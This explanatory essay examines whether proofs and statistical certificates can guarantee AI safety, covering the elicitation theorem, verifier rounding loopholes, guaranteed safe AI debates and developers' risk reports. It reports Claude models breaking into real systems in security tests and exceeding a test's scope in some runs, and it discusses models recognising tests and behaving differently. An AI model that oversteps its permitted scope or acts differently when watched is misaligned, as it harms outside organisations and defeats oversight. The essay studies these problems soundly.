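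Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that the filtered system chooses among approved replies in the same proportions as the original model, but this isn't true in general. Suppose a reply has two parts, and the first is equally likely to be A or B. Every continuation of A is acceptable, but only a tenth of the continuations of B are. Among the original model's acceptable replies, 91% begin with A, whereas a filter that regenerates only the second part leaves A and B equally likely. The risk limit doesn't depend on this theorem, because it comes from testing the filtered system itself.

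All these certificates require independent samples, and test prompts often aren't independent. Many are variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation correctly will probably handle the others too. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 prompts in groups of 25 mildly related ones provide only about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Likewise, 100 attacks by an expert who adapts each one to the last reply count as a single trial.

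Developers' reports often make it hard to tell what counts as a trial. Kaur cites a test of Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful reply. The model answered each prompt five times, but the report didn't give the number of harmful replies, so readers can't calculate how often a user would have received one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the report leaves out the number of trials and how the rate was rounded.

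Even a perfect sample supports conclusions only about the distribution it came from. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested a scheme for keeping a model's error rate below 20%, in which the model answers only when its stated confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the question on. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the researchers certified this bound for Qwen2.5-14B, which answered 99.8% of the test questions with an error rate of 8.1%. With thresholds chosen on ARC, the error rate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was 21% for Qwen2.5-14B, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and almost 50% for Llama-3.1-8B.

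Larger samples from the first set of questions would not have fixed this, and large samples can take a lot of computing time. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies the detection of harmful prompts that an attacker has altered, using a million samples for each certificate. Certifying 50 prompts in every configuration took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Each certificate has 99% confidence on its own, so the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong could be as high as 50%.

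## Judging whether a bound supports a safety claim

The proved accuracy of 95.3% for Max-of-4 allows for mistakes on about 787,000 inputs. Someone who enters random numbers would get a wrong answer at most about once in 21 tries, but an adversary who knows a failing input can enter it every time. A guarantee against an adversary therefore has to hold for every input they can send, which for a public chatbot means every prompt up to the maximum length.

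### Whether any behaviour can be prompted

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem that seems to rule out such guarantees, but the theorem assumes more than that a behaviour has a positive probability. Wolf and colleagues summarise it as showing that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring it out, and longer prompts do so more reliably. On that summary, the theorem would apply to every harmful reply of every chatbot that samples directly from its softmax output, because softmax gives every reply a positive probability.

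The proof treats the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$, with a small weight α, and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

A prompt *s* changes the weights by Bayes' rule. The odds that the bad component is now in control are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After three sentences the two components are equally likely, and after five the odds are 10,000 to 1 in favor of the bad one. The model then continues the text almost exactly as the bad component would.

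Let β be the least amount by which each sentence raises the logarithm of these odds on average. Behaviour has a score between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good), and the bad component's average score never exceeds some negative number γ. Then there is a prompt of

$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log 4\right)$$

sentences that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Because of the logarithm, making the bad component rarer helps very little. If β is 5, a thousandfold reduction in α lengthens the prompt by only 1.4 sentences.

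The theorem assumes that the bad component keeps misbehaving whatever the prompt, and stays distinguishable from the good component however long the text gets. Some models with a positive probability of harm don't meet these conditions. For example, if a model ignores its prompt and makes each sentence harmful independently with a probability of 1%, no prompt can raise that probability. The theorem doesn't apply, because the model has no component that keeps misbehaving. The probability of *n* harmful sentences in a row is 0.01^*n*, which soon falls below any fixed α.

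Real language models do respond to context, so the assumptions are more plausible for them. Wolf and colleagues point out that training text comes from many sources, some polite and some toxic, and that a model of such text is a mixture of its sources. This is a good argument about a model just after pretraining. But safety training then changes the weights, and nobody has shown that a persistent bad component must remain.

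The researchers could not extract the components of a real model, so they tested the theory with a stand-in. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable, had it write prompts, and gave these to the original model. The original model became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what the formula predicts. An opening instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Across their experiments, β was between 5 and 20 and log(1/α) was between 18 and 30. For ε = 0.1, these values give prompt lengths of two to seven sentences.

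These experiments covered disagreeableness and anti-immigration opinions, which a model can express in almost any sentence. They are weaker evidence about a behaviour such as giving working instructions for a weapon, which takes knowledge as well as attitude. Still, a proof that no prompt brings out a behaviour has to show that the model violates the theorem's assumptions. Limiting the proof to prompts shorter than the length given by the formula would avoid contradicting the theorem, but a limit of a few sentences would make most chatbots useless.

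### Blocking a word and blocking its meaning

If a developer deletes a token from the list of candidates before each draw, the model can't output that token, but it can still express the same meaning with other tokens. Suppose a company plans to buy a firm called Acme and doesn't want its chatbot to reveal this. The developer blocks every token sequence that spells "Acme". The chatbot can still describe the firm without naming it, or put hyphens between the letters. It can also answer "yes" if a user asks "Is it Acme?", and what that "yes" reveals depends on the question. The guarantee that the chatbot never writes "Acme" still holds in these cases, but it doesn't protect the secret.

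More sophisticated checkers narrow this gap but don't close it. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so BEAVER's bounds hold only relative to its checker. They also note that anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the filters around it. An attacker can remove a block on tokens in the same way, so for a model with public weights, only a guarantee about the weights themselves offers much protection.

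The gap can widen when developers optimise against the checker. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so when a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, training a model until a toxicity classifier rarely flags its replies may teach it insults that the classifier misses. The proved bound would then improve while the model stayed just as harmful. Theory about training also relies on an accurate measure. The limits derived in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) assume an ideal reward that scores every reply correctly.

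It is sometimes easier to specify what a whole system should do than what one part should do. For a self-driving car, nobody can define the correct label for every possible camera image, but "the car doesn't hit anything" is fairly precise. Proving that requires a description of the road and other drivers as well as the network.

### The model in the proof and the model in use

Most of the proofs in earlier sections assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which is 1 in exact arithmetic. A computer that uses double precision and rounds down gets 0, because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 exactly. Subtracting before adding gives 1, so the result also depends on the order of operations. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 256 + 1 − 256 gives 0 for the same reason.

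Someone could hide a fault this way. Suppose part of a network computes

$$100\times\big((256+x)-256-x\big)$$

and adds the result to the margin. In exact arithmetic this is zero for every *x*, so a proof can correctly ignore it. If the computer rounds each step to bfloat16, the result for *x* = 1 is −100, enough to overturn most margins.

Rounding also breaks guarantees about networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used an efficient search to find inputs to a trained network that contradicted a supposedly exact verifier's claims of robustness. They also constructed networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results.

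Some verifiers allow for the rounding in their own calculations. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, even these bound the outputs of the ideal full-precision network instead of the one that runs. The network that runs can also give different results for the same input. *TAO* (2025) lists several reasons, including the order in which the hardware adds numbers and the way the software merges steps. Forcing every run to give the same result is possible, but it slows the network down and takes engineering effort.

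Subtracting a small allowance for rounding should be enough for a one-layer model with clear margins, but for a deep model the allowance could become too large to be useful. Each layer adds rounding error, and a worst-case proof has to allow for later layers magnifying it, by a factor of as much as 10⁶⁰ in the earlier example of a 12-layer model with normalisation.

Developers also fine-tune, compress and update models. With a proof like the one for Max-of-K, the developer only has to repeat the computation after each change, because the general argument holds for any weights. A proof about a specially built model is harder to transfer. For example, Somani's proof about the quotation circuit does not cover the original model or the rounding that occurs when the circuit runs in ordinary software.

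### Replies that become actions

A model that uses tools writes commands, reads the results and writes more commands, sometimes for thousands of steps. A bound on the first 32 tokens covers very little of this. A longer proof would also have to predict how the outside world responds, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in that prediction add up. Suppose one can prove that a system stays safe for *n* steps according to a model of the world, and that this model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The system then stays safe in reality with a probability of at least

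$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If ε is one in a thousand, this is 97% for 30 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

A single false assumption can also stop a proof from supporting a safety claim. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. According to the test instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The same command is harmless in a simulation and a break-in outside it, so no rule about the text alone could have distinguished the two. A proof that assumed an isolated network would still have been valid, but it would not have protected those organisations.

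The mistake was also hard to detect afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

In another test, the assumption about the network was correct and the model still caused harm. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Proving that a model won't do this would first require defining the intended scope precisely enough for a computer to check every action against it.

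### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, think this kind of work is necessary despite the difficulty. They argue that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their proposal combines a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

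They argue mainly that testing can't justify enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

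A guarantee can be about each plan or program that the AI produces, rather than about its weights. A verifier can check each output before anyone uses it, and the AI can remain a black box. For instance, a language model could translate a program from one language to another, and the verifier could prove that both versions do the same thing. This avoids nearly all the difficulties of bounding a transformer's logits.

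Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. A sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9, so a proof about Max-of-4 ranks very high. But that proof needs no world model, because the largest of four numbers doesn't depend on any facts about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious examples include medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate, where the world model would be the hardest part.

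Supporters have demonstrated much simpler things. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of the 17, described an automated method that extracts a learned algorithm from a network as Python code. His team translated the code into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set. Tegmark called this a toy example. The proof may not carry over to the network, as with the programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from transformers, but one could avoid this problem by running the program instead of the network.

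### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally verified that certain internal bugs wouldn't cause the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software to fail, but this didn't prove that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

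The specifications that matter most to safety would require far more modelling. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and their work produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

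In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

One commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. That guarantee requires comparing sequences with a list, not simulating a body. But they also propose an AI that verifies whether the risk of harmful uses of any given sequence is below a set limit. Dickson's objection is much stronger against this broader proposal than against the narrower one.

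Steve Omohundro, another of the 17, answered in the discussion of Dickson's essay that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of checking one's own meaning are NP-complete. Omohundro's answer applies here too, because this is also a worst-case result, which careful design might avoid.

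Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers' models rest on it. Other commenters disputed how much this helps. One pointed out that nobody could use the fundamental laws alone to predict in detail how water freezes. Scientists choose different approximations for each problem and check them against experiments, and a formal proof would have to bound the error of every approximation.

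Another objection in the same discussion applies even where physics doesn't matter. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that is a statement about the program. Proving that the program does no harm to anything else would include proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet, which would require a description of every such server and every way it can fail.

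Omohundro's own goals were narrower. He wanted to protect infrastructure, such as cryptographic keys and the hardware that AI runs on, and to let untrusted AIs submit designs with proofs that a trusted program can check. These goals are compatible with most of Dickson's objections, but Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Chatbot users have the same problem because they can't see which model is answering. *TAO* offers a partial solution, a protocol that checks whether a provider ran the stated network, up to rounding error, and traces any dispute to a single operation. The protocol could connect a proof to the system in use, but it doesn't show that the network is safe.

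### What compact proofs could contribute

In early 2025, Gross told Filan not to expect compact proofs about deployed language models in their existing form, because the bounds would become vacuous before the proofs became much shorter than running the model. Gross saw no fundamental obstacle if the stakes were high enough for developers to change a model until it matched their understanding of it, though this would take a lot of hard work.

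Gross was less worried about the specification. He suggested starting with a weak substitute for safety, for example that a second model wouldn't classify the first model's output as dangerous for any random input up to some length. A short proof of this would show which parts of the first model affect the second model's classification, and these might also be the parts that matter for real safety. Filan objected that an output can look good without being good. Gross replied that knowing exactly why it looks good would help people find the difference. But this requires a short proof, and Filan became more pessimistic about getting one when he realised how much it would reveal. Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

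A narrow specification can sometimes rule out a wide range of failures. Gross's example is a proof that a web browser never prints a page unless the user clicks "print". An attacker who could run any code on the browser could make it print, so the proof also rules out such attacks. The proof must rule out unrequested printing entirely, because an attacker may still be able to cause it if it is merely rare. For a language model that uses plain sampling, guaranteeing that an output never occurs requires a restriction in the surrounding software.

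Gross also uses proofs to measure understanding, which could help people judge explanations written by AI. OpenAI used one language model to describe the neurons of another, but it was hard to tell how much to trust the descriptions. If an AI has to turn its explanation into a short proof with a tight bound, it can't score well just by sounding plausible.

Existing methods have gaps when judged by this standard. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations across all its layers as combinations of recurring features. Gross said that even if a crosscoder reproduced every activation perfectly, a proof would still need information about how the features interact. Gross also acknowledged that a proof based on a crosscoder might take as much computation as brute force.

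For critical systems that need guarantees about behaviour, Gross preferred to have AI write a small program and prove it correct, rather than use a language model. Verified software usually needs 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code, so the Linux operating system, with 30 million lines of code, would need between 300 million and 3 billion lines of proof. AI could write this much if someone paid for the computing time. However, an almost correct proof is still invalid, and proof assistants slow down badly on large proofs. One calculation in Gross's doctoral thesis would have taken more than 4 million years to check.

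Gross expected AI to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. It did, and AI has since proved much harder theorems. Better provers make large amounts of verified software more realistic, but they can't find a short proof about a large network if none exists. Some tasks may also need a system too complicated to verify. Filan gave the examples of pilots and air traffic controllers, whom nobody has yet replaced with a simple program.

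### How developers argue for safety today

Developers currently argue for the safety of their most capable models without proofs about the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, exercises with deliberately adversarial training, and tests of the models' behaviour. The company also relies on monitoring, isolated test environments and reviews of code changes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

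In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent evaluator, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

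An argument from limited capability has an advantage over the proofs in earlier sections because nobody has to specify the attack in advance. If a model can't carry out a complex attack, no prompt or tool will make it do so. But the evidence for such a limit comes from tests, and the argument no longer holds once the models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

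Anthropic lists two limitations of its argument that a proof could in principle remove. Its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some misalignment may appear only in circumstances that are hard to find. A proof over all inputs would cover those circumstances, and it wouldn't depend on how a model behaves during testing. Such a proof would need a formal definition of misaligned behaviour and a bound that isn't vacuous for a model of this size, and nobody has either.

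The isolated test environments are a more practical target. "No data leaves this network" is a precise statement about ordinary software and hardware, and checking it on the actual machines before each test could have caught the configuration mistake behind Anthropic's four incidents. That check would not have prevented the harm in the British test, where the evaluators had turned on internet access themselves.
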